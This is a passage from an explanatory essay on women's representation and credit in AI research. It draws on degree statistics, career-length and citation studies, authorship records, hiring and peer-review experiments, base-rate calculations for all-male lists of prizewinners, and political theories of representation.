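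The SVM is the best case for comparison, because two men and two women share most of the credit and two award juries have divided it differently. ACM gave its 2008 Kanellakis Award to Cortes and Vapnik. The BBVA Foundation, in Spain, gave its 2020 award for information technology to Guyon, Vapnik and Bernhard Schölkopf, who had extended the theory of kernels. Cortes and Guyon therefore received one award each, while Boser, who wrote the first program and is listed first on the first paper, received neither.

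Elsewhere, credit has tended to go to whoever was already well known. LeCun is famous, but his co-authors Solla and Denker are not. Sutton shared the Turing Award for 2024 with Andrew Barto, but his co-authors Precup and Singh did not receive it. In both cases, the less recognized co-authors were a woman and a man. The most famous ImageNet author is a woman, and few people outside the field could name Deng, the first author.

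These comparisons are evidence against the simple claim that men took the credit for women's work. They cannot rule out bias, because there are fewer than a dozen and they include only women who are on record through a paper, a prize or a biography. If a laboratory thanked a woman in the acknowledgements for work that would have made a man an author, her contribution would not appear in a list of joint papers.

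## How many women were in the field

The number of women a fair list of founders would include depends on how many there were to choose from. The longest record for computing in the United States is the National Center for Education Statistics' *Degrees in computer and information sciences conferred by postsecondary institutions* (2022). It begins in 1964–65, when American colleges gave 87 bachelor's degrees in the subject, four of them to women. Women's share then rose for almost twenty years, fell for more than twenty, and has since partly recovered.

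### Degrees in computing since the 1960s

Women's share of US bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences peaked at 37.1 per cent in 1983–84 and had fallen to 17.6 per cent by 2007–08. The table shows the percentage of US degrees in the field that women earned.

| Academic year | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–71 | 13.6 | 10.3 | 2.3 |
| 1977–78 | 25.7 | 18.7 | 7.7 |
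| 1983–84 | 37.1 | 29.3 | 10.4 |
| 1990–91 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 13.6 |
| 2000–01 | 27.7 | 33.8 | 17.7 |
| 2010–11 | 17.6 | 28.2 | 20.2 |
| 2020–21 | 21.9 | 33.8 | 25.3 |

Women's share of degrees fell sharply only at the bachelor's level. Their share of doctorates kept rising, and by 2010–11 it was higher than their share of bachelor's degrees. One reason is that many graduate students come from abroad, so the women who earn American doctorates often did not earn American bachelor's degrees.

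Most of the decline happened in two periods when the subject was shrinking. Between 1985–86 and 1995–96 the number of women graduating each year fell by 55 per cent, from 15,129 to 6,749, while the number of men fell by 35 per cent. Numbers then grew, and women's share held at 27 or 28 per cent. After the dot-com crash, between 2002–03 and 2008–09, the number of women fell by 56 per cent and the number of men by 26 per cent. A good explanation of the decline therefore has to cover why women left the subject faster than men whenever it contracted.

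More recent figures show a partial recovery. The National Girls Collaborative Project's *STEM Statistics* puts women's share of computer science bachelor's degrees at 23 per cent in 2023. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers only doctorate-granting departments in the United States and Canada, puts it at 25.1 per cent in 2024–25. But in the departments that the Association has tracked since 2020, the number of computer science undergraduates fell by 4.1 per cent in 2025, and the number of women among them fell by 6 per cent. Women's numbers also fell faster than the total in the two earlier contractions, although one year of data is limited evidence that the pattern is repeating.

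### Historians' explanations

The army hired women to operate ENIAC because it regarded the work as clerical, and historians have tried to establish how programming became a job for men. Nathan Ensmenger's *The Computer Boys Take Over* (2010) examines hiring. Employers in the 1950s and 1960s could not find enough programmers, and they screened applicants with personality profiles and aptitude tests full of mathematical puzzles. One 1960s profile, based on a survey of mostly men, concluded that programmers had little interest in people. Ensmenger argues that employers who relied on such tools kept hiring the same type of man, until that type seemed natural for the job. His sources are trade magazines, advertisements, test papers and industry studies, which are better evidence of what employers wanted than of whom they turned away. Women's share of computer science degrees also kept rising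 until the mid-1980s, long after the tests had spread, so the tests may explain the popular image of the programmer but do not by themselves explain the later fall in that share.

In *Programmed Inequality* (2017), which relies heavily on government archives, Mar Hicks found a more deliberate process in Britain. In the 1950s women ran most of the civil service's office machines and early computers, in low grades that the Treasury left out of its equal pay settlement because hardly any men worked in them. In the 1960s senior officials came to see computers as tools of management. They created better-paid posts and recruited young men to fill them, and some women trained the men who would become their managers. Because officials wrote down their reasons, Hicks has the best evidence of intent of any of these historians. However, it covers only one employer in one country and provides little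 evidence of why American students chose a subject.

Janet Abbate's *Recoding Gender* (2012) covers both countries and draws on dozens of interviews with women who worked in computing from the 1940s onwards. Many remembered the early decades as fairly open, because employers were short of staff and nobody yet had a degree in the subject, but they also described trouble with childcare, pay and promotion. Abbate argues that the campaign to turn programming into "software engineering", which began in the late 1960s, tied programming to engineering, a profession with almost no women. The interviews give motives and daily detail that degree counts can't. But most of the women interviewed had stayed in computing and done well, and those who left early might have described it differently.

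For *Unlocking the Clubhouse* (2002), Jane Margolis and Allan Fisher interviewed about a hundred computer science undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1990s. Many of the men had grown up with a computer that the family treated as theirs, and they could already program when they arrived. The women had less experience on average. Some mistook the men's head start for talent and lost confidence, even when their own grades were good.

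This explanation fits the first contraction well. The sharpest one-year drop of the 1980s, from 34.7 to 32.4 per cent, came with the class of 1988, most of whom had started college around 1984, soon after home computers became common. The explanation fits the second contraction less well, since most American households owned a computer by 2003. Eric Roberts, a computer scientist at Stanford, has suggested that the 1980s contraction also happened because departments with too many students and too few teachers restricted entry, which favoured applicants who had programmed before.

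Carnegie Mellon then gave less weight to programming experience in admissions and made several other changes. Women's share of the entering class rose from 7 per cent in 1995 to 42 per cent in 2000. There was no comparison department, and a university with that many strong applicants has more freedom than most. Even so, such a fast rise suggests that the university's rules, and not only girls' choices, had been keeping the share low.

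### Doctorates in the years when the founders trained

Most people who win prizes for AI research have doctorates, so women's share of doctorates is a better base rate for founders than their share of bachelor's degrees, which was much higher. In 1970–71 three women in the United States earned a doctorate in computer science. Over the 1970s women earned 167 of 2,034 doctorates, or 8 per cent, and over the 1980s 454 of 3,588, or 13 per cent. In the ten years after 1983–84, their share never passed 16 per cent, so the undergraduate peak of 37 per cent is far too high a base rate for founders.

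Women earned 7.7 per cent of American doctorates in computer science in the academic year ending in 1978, when Hinton finished his doctorate. The share was 13.9 per cent for the year ending in 1987, when LeCun finished his, and 13.6 per cent for the year ending in 1991, when Bengio finished his. The three men studied in Edinburgh, Paris and Montreal, so the American figures are only a stand-in for those places. The Dartmouth proposers trained before universities gave degrees in computer science.

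A further difficulty is that people came to AI from other fields. Gail Carpenter was a mathematician, Sara Solla a physicist, and Karen Spärck Jones had studied history and philosophy. Women's share still varies widely between such fields. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate and sex*, women earned 11.9 per cent of US doctorates in theoretical and mathematical physics in 2024, 34.5 per cent in statistics, 54.1 per cent in linguistics and 65.7 per cent in cognitive psychology. A historian who counts only computer scientists will get a different base rate from one who includes everyone working on language or the mind.

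### Shorter careers and equal yearly output

Even a correct count of new doctorates would not show what happened in later careers. Huang, Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Historical comparison of gender inequality in scientific careers across countries and disciplines*, reconstructed the publishing careers of 1.5 million scientists in 83 countries who published their last paper between 1955 and 2010. On average the men published 13.2 papers in a career and the women 9.6, a gap of 27 per cent.

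The gap seems to reflect women's shorter careers rather than slower publishing. Women averaged 1.33 papers a year and men 1.32. Huang and colleagues found similarly close rates in every country and discipline they examined, and in two other databases, including DBLP, which specialises in computer science. But women averaged 9.3 years between their first and last papers, compared with 11.0 for men. In a typical year, 10.8 per cent of the women and 9.0 per cent of the men published their last paper, and women were more likely than men to stop publishing at every career stage.

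Further tests support this reading. When the researchers paired each woman with a man from the same discipline whose career had lasted exactly as long, the gap in total papers shrank from 31.0 to 7.8 per cent. When they simulated men dropping out at women's rates, about two thirds of the gap disappeared. The remaining gap in total papers, of 8 or 9 per cent, has some other cause. They also compared women and men with the same number of papers, and the difference in total citations vanished. Pairing people cannot rule out hidden differences, such as research funding or family demands.

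Small differences in the rate at which researchers stop publishing add up over time. Suppose 100 women and 900 men enter a field together, and each year 10.8 per cent of the remaining women and 9.0 per cent of the remaining men stop publishing. After twenty years, about 10 women and 136 men are still publishing, and women's share has fallen from 10 per cent to 7. Prizes for neural networks came late, to people who had persisted for decades, so women's share of the researchers who stayed is more relevant than their share of entrants.

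Researchers who stop publishing may still work in the field, and this is common in computing. The Computing Research Association reports that 61.7 per cent of new computing PhDs from American universities whose jobs are known went into industry in 2025, where many people do research that they never publish. Huang and colleagues could not count such work. They also had to leave out everyone still active after 2010, which excludes the whole period in which deep learning became famous.

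### Women in AI research and AI jobs now

Women earned 51 of the 295 US doctorates awarded specifically in artificial intelligence in 2024, or 17.3 per cent. Women in Academia Report's *The Large Gender Gap in Doctoral Awards in Specific Disciplines* (2024) gives 20.4 per cent for 2023, but the field is so small that nine more women in 2024 would have closed the difference. Many AI researchers take their doctorates in computer science, where women earned 23.8 per cent in 2024. The Computing Research Association's figure for the following academic year, from a different set of universities, is 23.6 per cent, and women's share in the departments it follows has hardly changed in five years.

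Women's share is somewhat higher in counts of people who produce AI research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies AI authors and inventors by their papers, datasets and models. Women made up 27.65 per cent of these authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 17.5 per cent in Japan and 32.3 per cent in Saudi Arabia, the highest share among the 21 countries. In almost every country the share had been flat since 2010, although the number of people in AI had grown greatly. The American figure may exceed the doctoral one because only 42 per cent of the people Zeki identified there have a doctorate.

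The World Economic Forum (2025) reported a more hopeful trend. Among LinkedIn members who listed AI engineering skills, the share of women rose from 23.5 per cent in 2018 to 29.4 per cent in 2025. But people can list a skill without having an AI job or any publications. The two trends are compatible if more women are learning to use AI while the share of women among those who build it stays the same.

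LinkedIn figures in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) show that women were 26 per cent of new hires for AI roles in the United States in 2025 and half of new hires for other jobs. CIO Dive reported from the same study that women held 20 per cent of "head of AI" jobs and 18 per cent of technical staff positions, a category that includes many of the researchers at the leading AI laboratories. Across 27 countries, women held 13 per cent of the top AI executive posts at AI companies. Women tend to hold a smaller share of jobs the closer those jobs are to the kind that might make someone a founder.

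### The 12 per cent estimate, and guessing gender from names

For several years the most quoted figure was 12 per cent, lower than any of these. It came from *Wired* magazine and Element AI, a Montreal company, which in 2018 estimated the share of women among leading machine learning researchers by counting contributors to three big 2017 conferences. A year later Element AI counted authors at 21 conferences and found that 18 per cent were women. The field cannot have changed that much in a year, so the choice of conferences probably explains most of the difference. The 12 per cent was a reasonable estimate for a small elite in 2017, but not for AI researchers in general or for the present.

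Old figures remain in use because new ones are hard to get. Vargas-Solar (2025), in *Bridging the Divide*, describes the data as fragmented, often proprietary and seldom detailed enough to track individual careers. The chapter itself repeats the figure that women make up 22 per cent of AI professionals worldwide, which it attributes in one place to a 2018 World Economic Forum report.

Conferences and journals rarely record an author's gender, so researchers usually infer it from the first name. A program looks up the name in a large list, such as birth records, and checks what share of people with that name are women. It labels the author a woman if nearly all of them are women, and a man if nearly all are men. It leaves out authors whose names are more evenly shared and those who give only initials. A name's usual gender can also vary by country. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name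 in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. The method also cannot identify people who are neither men nor women. LinkedIn's researchers usually rely on first names too, along with the pronouns some members list on their profiles.

Chinese names are the hardest to classify by gender. The Chinese characters in a name often suggest whether the person is a woman or a man, but several characters can share one spelling in the Latin alphabet. The ImageNet paper has two authors with "Jia" in their first names: Jia Deng, who is a man, and Li-Jia Li, who is a woman.

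Huang and colleagues could assign a gender to only about 3 million of the 7.9 million authors in their database, and their study largely lacks authors from China, Japan, Korea, Brazil, Malaysia and Singapore. This is a serious gap for AI because China produced 17.8 per cent of the world's AI publications in 2024, compared with 7.3 per cent for the United States, according to Stanford HAI. Zeki's data also exclude China entirely.

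Leaving out authors whom a program cannot label can make the published share of women too high or too low. If the program labels 600 of 1,000 authors and finds 120 women among them, the published share will be 20 per cent. If 10 per cent of the other 400 are women, the true share is 16 per cent, and if 30 per cent are, it is 24 per cent. Readers cannot tell from the 600 labelled names which is right.

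### What an all-male list can show

With a base rate, it is possible to work out how often a list would contain no women by chance. Suppose a share p of the pool are women, and a committee picks k people from a large pool without regard to gender, each pick independent of the others. The chance that any one pick is a man is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them are men is:

(1 − p)ᵏ

With 10 per cent women and three picks, this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent.

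| Women in the pool | A list of three is all male | A list of twelve is all male |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 54% |
| 10% | 73% | 28% |
| 20% | 51% | 7% |
| 28% | 37% | 2% |

A fair committee choosing three prizewinners from a pool like that of the 1970s and 1980s would therefore usually choose three men. The chance is 69 per cent, using the American doctoral shares for the years in which Hinton, LeCun and Bengio finished their doctorates. The base rate matters more for a list of twelve, and doctoral shares are the wrong base rate for the *New York Times* list, which consisted mainly of executives and investors. If women hold 13 per cent of the top posts, as LinkedIn found more recently, a fair selection of twelve people would be all men 19 per cent of the time.

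These numbers do not show that the selection was fair. If a pool is 20 per cent women and a committee is half as likely to pick a woman as an equally good man, each pick is a woman with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or 11 per cent. A list of three is then all male 70 per cent of the time. A fair committee choosing from a pool with 11 per cent women would produce all-male lists at the same rate. However long the list of names, telling the two cases apart requires knowing the share of women in the pool.

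Short lists are also weak evidence about bias, even when the share of women in the pool is known. If the pool is 20 per cent women, the biased committee produces an all-male list of three 70 per cent of the time and the fair one 51 per cent, so such a list should hardly change anyone's mind. Under fair selection, a list needs at least 14 names before the chance of its being all male falls below one in twenty when the pool is 20 per cent women, and at least 29 when it is 10 per cent.

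The assumption of independence is also doubtful. LeCun had worked in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, Bengio had worked with LeCun at Bell Laboratories, and the prize rewarded a line of research that the three had kept going together. If women make up 10 per cent of the pool, the chance of an all-male three is 73 per cent when each choice is independent. In the extreme case, where the committee picks one person and the other two always come from that person's all-male or all-female circle, the chance is 90 per cent. The true figure probably lies between the two. Links of this kind make all-male lists more common even if nobody on the committee thinks about gender, although men may have had an easier time getting into the circle.

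That last possibility affects the base rate too. The calculation takes the pool as given, but the officials Hicks describes and Carnegie Mellon's old admissions rules both influenced who was in it, so a committee can choose fairly from a pool that employers and universities filled unfairly. The most relevant pool for the "godfathers" is the small group of people still working on neural networks around 2000, and nobody seems to have counted the women in it.

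## Who gets credit: citation studies and experiments on bias

Head counts show how many women could have received credit, but not whether they received as much as men did for similar work. To find out, researchers have compared citations, checked university payrolls against lists of authors, and sent professors identical applications under a man's or a woman's name. Some of this research covers computer science, but very little covers AI.

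### The Matilda effect

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how well-known scientists receive credit for work they did only in part, or not at all. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. In *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science* (1993), the historian Margaret Rossiter pointed out that sociologists had mostly studied the scientists who benefited. She used the term "Matilda effect" for the tendency to overlook women's scientific work or credit it to men. She named it after Matilda Joslyn Gage, a nineteenth-century American suffragist who had described this tendency and whom historians then largely forgot.

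Rossiter collected examples from nine centuries. In the twelfth century a monk copied a treatise by Trotula, a woman physician, and gave her name a masculine ending because he assumed the author was a man. In 1905 Nettie Stevens and Edwin Wilson each discovered that chromosomes determine sex, but textbooks credit Wilson. Lise Meitner worked with Otto Hahn for decades and recognised that the two of them had achieved nuclear fission, yet Hahn alone received the Nobel Prize. Harriet Zuckerman did most of the research behind the Matthew effect, and Merton later admitted that he should have named her as a co-author.

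Rossiter chose these cases because the women in them had lost credit, so they show that this happened but not how often. She acknowledged exceptions such as Marie Curie, and she opened her paper with a man, the physicist Marian Smoluchowski, whom Albert Einstein had overshadowed. She also asked how famous a competent but ordinary scientist should be, and noted that without some scale, nobody can tell how upset to be when such a scientist is forgotten. To separate the Matilda effect from the Matthew effect, researchers therefore need to compare women with equally well-known men.

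Rossiter also criticised the sociologist Jonathan Cole, who had argued in *Fair Science* (1979) that women held lower academic ranks because they published less and received fewer citations. His argument assumes that citations measure merit. If scientists cite women less than men for equally good work, women's low citation counts result from unfair treatment and cannot justify their lower ranks.

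### Citations in computer science

Across the sciences, most studies find that women receive fewer citations than men on average, according to *Gender gap in citations, h-index, and representation*. For computer science, Nakajima, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science*, examined 752,742 citations among 394,432 conference and journal papers. They inferred gender from names and sorted the papers by the gender of their first and last authors, who usually play the main roles. Men held both positions in 75.6 per cent of the papers ("men-led") and women held both in 5.5 per cent ("women-led"). Single-author papers were grouped by that author's gender. The researchers excluded citations to an author's own work and to that of close collaborators.

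They then estimated how many citations each group would have received if gender made no difference. They kept every reference list at its real length, replaced each reference with a randomly chosen paper, repeated this 100 times and took the average. The gap is:

(observed citations − expected citations) ÷ expected citations

The result depends on which papers may serve as replacements. When the researchers allowed any paper from the previous ten years, women-led papers received 9.6 per cent fewer citations than estimated. Part of that gap is a composition effect, meaning it arises because women and men work in different subfields or jobs. So the researchers required each replacement to match the original in country, research topic and rank of conference or journal, and the shortfall dropped to 6.3 per cent. It stayed at 6.3 per cent when they also required a similar number of earlier citations.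 Women-led papers received 35,887 citations against an estimated 38,292, a shortfall of one citation for every nine papers.

The gap was larger at conferences and in some parts of AI, as the table shows for the strictest version of the estimate.

| Women-led papers in | Citations compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| All journals | −3.8% |
| Top-ranked journals | −5.8% |
| All conferences | −11.5% |
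| Top-ranked conferences | −18.1% |
| Artificial intelligence | −9.7% |
| Computer vision | −19.1% |

AI researchers present much of their most important work at leading conferences, so the larger figures are the relevant ones for this field. *Quantifying gendered citation imbalance in computer science conferences* (2024), an earlier study by the same team, also found the greatest imbalance at the highest-ranked conferences. At conferences one rank below the top, the gap was only 2.5 per cent, which could be due to chance, so it does not grow steadily with prestige. Nakajima and colleagues suggest that tight deadlines and page limits lead authors to cite work that is already well known, but they did not test this.

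Men-led papers cited women-led papers 11.3 per cent less than expected, while women-led papers cited other women-led papers 9.7 per cent more than expected. The shortfall was 19.2 per cent when a leading author was among the most cited 1 per cent of men, compared with 11.6 per cent for similar papers without such an author.

The study did not measure the quality of papers, so "expected" citations are those typical of similar papers, not those a paper deserved. The researchers also did not match papers by number of authors. A solo paper by a woman always counts as women-led, but a joint paper counts only if both the first and the last author are women, which is uncommon in a field with about four men to every woman. Solo papers therefore probably make up a larger share of the women-led group than of the men-led group, and they tend to attract fewer citations. Papers with a woman in just one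 of the two positions, which always have at least two authors, fell short by no more than 1.9 per cent. Some of the 6.3 per cent shortfall may therefore reflect whether people write alone or together, rather than whom they choose to cite. The data also largely omit researchers in China.

*Gender-Specific Patterns in the Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem* (Hajibabaei, Schiffauerova and Ebadi, 2021) covers 39,679 publications from 2000 to 2019 that mentioned artificial intelligence, machine learning or deep learning. Women made up 27 per cent of the 114,371 authors. About 36 per cent of the links between co-authors joined a woman and a man, close to the 38 per cent expected if people had chosen collaborators without regard to gender.

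Hajibabaei and colleagues then picked out the 5 per cent of authors who did most to connect separate groups of researchers. In this central group, women averaged 20.6 citations and men 28.2. Adjusting for field and year did not remove the difference. But the women had also published fewer papers (3.5 against 4.1) and had shorter careers in the data (4.9 years against 6.1). Hajibabaei and colleagues did not match women and men by number of papers, which removed the citation gap in the study by Huang and colleagues.

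The way the central group was chosen may also exaggerate the gap. Its 1,523 women and 4,197 men are almost exactly 5 per cent of each gender, so the researchers seem to have applied separate cut-offs to women and men. Men were on average more central in the network, so the women in the group were probably less well connected than the men. The list of the 114 most central authors overall avoids this problem. It included 15 women, or 13 per cent, which is half of women's share of the field. But most of the 114 worked on health and biology, so the list is weak evidence of who developed the methods of machine learning.

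### The people missing from the list of authors

Citation studies cannot include anyone a laboratory left off a paper. *Women are credited less in science than men* (Ross, Glennon and colleagues, 2022) used payroll records to look for such people. American universities record the job title and employment dates of everyone they pay from a research grant. The researchers used these records to reconstruct 9,778 research teams with 128,859 members, then checked which members were named on the teams' 39,426 articles and 7,675 patents. Women made up 48 per cent of the workforce but only 35 per cent of the people who became authors.

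Part of that difference arises because the women and men held different jobs. Nearly half the women were research staff, who seldom become authors, and only 11 per cent were faculty members, compared with 20 per cent of the men. After Ross and colleagues adjusted for job title, days worked, date and team, a woman was still 13 per cent less likely than a man to be named on any given article from her team, and 58 per cent less likely to be named on a patent. The absolute differences are smaller. An average team member had about a 3.2 per cent chance of being an author of a given article, and for women the chance was about 0.4 percentage points lower.

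The gap was widest for influential work. Ross and colleagues found no clear difference for articles that nobody had cited, but women were 20 per cent less likely than men to be named as authors on an article with 25 citations. This matters here because people become known as founders through highly cited papers.

Payroll records show how long people worked but not what they did. "Research staff" covers many jobs, and women may more often do tasks that don't normally earn authorship. This can't easily explain the whole gap, because the gap also exists among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, whose work is more alike. In an *Author Correction* (2023), Ross and colleagues specified that, after adjustment, the gap remained for every job title except undergraduates. For articles, it remained in nine of thirteen fields, but they did not report AI separately.

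The same researchers surveyed published scientists, and 43 per cent of the women and 38 per cent of the men reported that colleagues had left them off a paper they had contributed to. Only 2,660 of about 28,000 people replied, and scientists with a grievance about authorship had more reason to reply, so non-response bias could be large.

A woman who does become an author may still receive less credit for joint work. In *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work* (2021), Heather Sarsons, Klarita Gërxhani, Ernesto Reuben and Arthur Schram studied the careers of academic economists in the United States. Men had similar chances of tenure, a permanent academic post, whether they wrote papers alone or with others, but women were less likely to receive tenure the more of their papers were joint, even after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the work. Because women may choose different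 collaborators than men do, the researchers also ran two experiments that removed this difference, and evaluators again gave women less credit for group work.

Economists usually list authors alphabetically, which doesn't show who did what and leaves more room for assumptions. Some theoretical branches of computer science do the same. In most machine learning papers, the order of names gives some indication of who did what, so the result may apply less strongly there. It could still apply to Gail Carpenter and Sara Solla, whose best-known papers were written with men.

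### Two hiring experiments with opposite results

Researchers can isolate the effect of gender in an experiment by changing only a name. In *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students* (2012), Corinne Moss-Racusin and colleagues asked science professors to assess an application for a laboratory manager job. Half the professors saw the name John on it and half saw Jennifer. On average they rated John as more competent and employable, and proposed a salary of about $30,200 for him and $26,500 for Jennifer. Women professors favoured John as much as men did.

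Three years later, *National hiring experiments reveal 2:1 faculty preference for women* (Williams and Ceci, 2015) reported the reverse. Professors asked to choose between finalists for an assistant professorship preferred women to equally qualified men by two to one. Only male economists showed no preference.

| | Moss-Racusin and colleagues | Williams and Ceci |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 127 professors in biology, chemistry and physics | 873 professors in biology, engineering, economics and psychology |
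| Job | Laboratory manager | Tenure-track assistant professor |
| Applicant's record | Good but mixed | Outstanding |
| Usual task | Rate one applicant | Rank three finalists |
| Preference | Men | Women |

Both results could be correct, because the experiments differ in almost every respect. Stereotypes can affect the assumptions an evaluator makes to fill the gaps in a mixed record. An evaluator who reads that two finalists are equally excellent doesn't need those assumptions, and may pick the woman because the department has few women. The editorial *Underrepresentation of Women in Science* recounts a follow-up experiment that fits this explanation. In *Women have substantial advantage in STEM faculty hiring*, Ceci and Williams (2015) made the male finalist slightly stronger than the woman, and her advantage disappeared, which suggests that the professors had used gender to break a tie.

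Critics doubted that the 2015 experiments resembled real hiring. The University of Wisconsin's WISELI, in *Commentary & Media Coverage*, lists more than a dozen responses to them, and In-Mind's *Gender equity in science* disputed the "grand claim of a post-sexist era in academic hiring". Most of the evaluators read short summaries that told them how good the candidates were, so they never had to judge a woman's research. They might also have guessed the purpose of the experiment and tried to look fair. Williams and Ceci had anticipated both objections, so they gave 35 engineering professors full CVs and asked another 127 professors to rate a single applicant, which makes the purpose harder to guess. Both groups favored women. But a real hiring committee also interviews candidates, argues about them and relies on contacts.

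Neither experiment included computer science, so records of actual hiring are more relevant to AI. Ceci and Williams reported that women in computer science received 0.55 job offers per application and men 0.19. But this rate depends partly on how many jobs a person applies for. A woman who applies to the four departments most likely to want her and receives two offers has a rate of 0.5, while an equally good man who applies to those four and sixteen others and receives the same two offers has a rate of 0.1. The figures are evidence against widespread bias in favour of men in these appointments, but they do not show how large an advantage women had.

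Bias against women at one stage of a career does not always lead to fewer women in the field. *The bachelor's to Ph.D. STEM pipeline no longer leaks more women than men* discusses an experiment in which professors more often ignored emails from prospective students when the sender was a woman. The size of this bias in a field did not predict the share of women in it, and the bias against white women was stronger in health fields than in computer science.

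### Hiding authors' names from reviewers

Computer scientists have produced better evidence about peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication. *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (2017), by Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin, describes an experiment at a leading conference on web search and data mining. Each paper went to two reviewers who saw the authors' names (single-blind review) and two who did not (double-blind review).

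Tomkins and colleagues estimated that when reviewers could see authors' names, the odds of a positive recommendation were multiplied by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company. The estimate for papers by women was unfavourable but not statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence for the Matthew effect in computer science but inconclusive about the Matilda effect. Favouring famous authors can still harm women as a group if fewer of them are famous.

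The International Conference on Learning Representations, a major deep learning conference, began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. Mengyi Sun, Jainabou Barry Danfa and Misha Teplitskiy compared scores before and after the change and found that the most prestigious authors received lower scores afterwards. Few decisions changed, because most of those papers were good enough to be accepted anyway. The study was not a randomised experiment, so other changes at the fast-growing conference may have contributed to the lower scores.

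Experiments that tested gender alone have had mixed results in other fields. In a 2013 study, "The Matilda Effect in Science Communication", both women and men judged research papers by men to be stronger, according to Smithsonian Magazine. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science* reports that, in experiments on academic reviewing, women's articles received similar quality scores whether or not reviewers knew the author's gender.

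### Beliefs about brilliance

In *Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines* (2015), Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian, Meredith Meyer and Edward Freeland suggested that fewer women enter fields whose members believe success requires raw talent, because a common stereotype associates such talent with men. They asked 1,820 academics in 30 fields, including computer science, how strongly they agreed, for example, that being a top scholar in their subject takes an aptitude "that just can't be taught". The more strongly a field's members agreed with such statements, the smaller women's share of its American doctorates tended to be. The correlation was −0.60, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none.

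A correlation across 30 fields cannot establish that the beliefs keep women out. People could come to associate a subject with genius because men dominate it, or a third factor could produce both. Donna Ginther and Shulamit Kahn argued that mathematics was such a factor. When they added test scores that reflect how mathematical each field is, beliefs about brilliance no longer predicted women's share. Cimpian and Leslie replied that the added measures overlapped too much for the analysis to separate their effects, and that other analyses still supported the hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is right, it concerns who enters a field, not how much credit women receive once there.

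### Six areas in which opponents looked for bias

Kahn later spent almost five years working with Wendy Williams and Stephen Ceci to try to settle the wider dispute. Inside Higher Ed describes Williams and Ceci as frequent critics of claims about gender bias in science, and Kahn as an economist with a record of revealing inequities in her own field. Their project was an "adversarial collaboration", in which researchers who disagree examine the evidence together. Their paper, *Exploring gender bias in six key domains of academic science* (Ceci, Kahn and Williams, 2023), reviewed hundreds of studies of tenure-track academics from 2000 to 2020.

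| Area | What they concluded |
|---|---|
| Hiring | Women had an advantage over comparable men |
| Research grants | Parity in the United States; men did better in Europe and Canada |
| Acceptance by journals | Parity |
| Letters of recommendation | Parity |
| Students' ratings of teachers | Bias against women |
| Salary | Bias against women; a gap of 3.6 per cent after adjustment |

Of these conclusions, the one on hiring applies most directly to AI, because computer science was among the mathematical fields in which women with new doctorates were more likely than men to become assistant professors. The journal result draws on more than 400,000 submissions but excludes conferences, where AI researchers compete hardest for recognition. The studies of recommendation letters came from psychology, medicine and four natural sciences. The six areas do not include citations, authorship or prizes,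 the forms of credit that do most to make someone a founder. Parity in grants and journal acceptance is therefore compatible with the gaps that Nakajima and colleagues and Ross and colleagues found.

Ceci, Kahn and Williams point out that men publish more, and that studies which ignore this may mistake a difference in output for bias. Their estimate of the salary gap, 3.6 per cent, adjusts for productivity and other factors. Without such adjustments, the usual estimate is 18 per cent. But if teams leave women off papers, as Ross and colleagues found, some of the difference in output results from bias, and adjusting for output hides that part. The true effect of bias on salaries could then be above 3.6 per cent, though probably far below 18.

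In two published commentaries, researchers questioned how much can be learned from the six areas. The economist Anne Preston agreed that the review gives women reason to expect rewards similar to men's for many of their efforts, but argued that the structure of academic careers still drives women out before they reach the points at which the review compares them with men. Alexandra Garr-Schultz and colleagues wrote about "masculine defaults", practices that reward traits or experience more common among men. One of their examples was the expectation that computer science students have already taken programming courses at school, which Carnegie Mellon had relaxed. Such a rule can exclude women even when every examiner treats Jennifer and John the same, so an experiment that only changes the name on an application would not detect it.

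## Whether a question about representation differs from a question about AI risk

If women receive less credit than men for similar work, the field should change how it gives credit. Whether the people in a field resemble the wider population is a separate question from whether their judgements about AI are sound. Some people confuse the two when they conclude that journalists and governments should ask women about AI risk because so few women work on AI. Political theorists have studied a similar problem in parliaments since the 1960s, and their distinctions apply fairly well here.

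### Resembling people and acting for them

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin pointed out that the word "representation" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sorts her account into four views. These views raise different questions about a woman on a government panel about AI.

| View | Question about the panel member |
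|---|---|
| Formalistic | Who appointed her, and who can remove her? |
| Symbolic | Do women accept her as standing for them? |
| Descriptive | Does she resemble the women outside the panel in traits or experience? |
| Substantive | Does she act in women's interests? |

Descriptive representation (having women in office) and substantive representation (acting for women's interests) often occur without each other. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, cites research on New Hampshire, which in the 1970s had the highest share of women legislators of any American state. The job paid $200 a year and attracted many older homemakers, most of whom did not see themselves as acting for women. Conversely, a parliament of men can pass a law that most women want.

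A researcher who gives an interview doesn't formally represent anyone, because no one elected her or can vote her out. But if the interviewer asks her what women think about AI, the audience may assume she is speaking for all women, whether or not she wants to.

### When shared identity matters

Pitkin thought people should choose representatives for what they do rather than what they look like. Mansbridge agreed that substantive representation is the main test, but argued that in some circumstances a group's own members represent it better.

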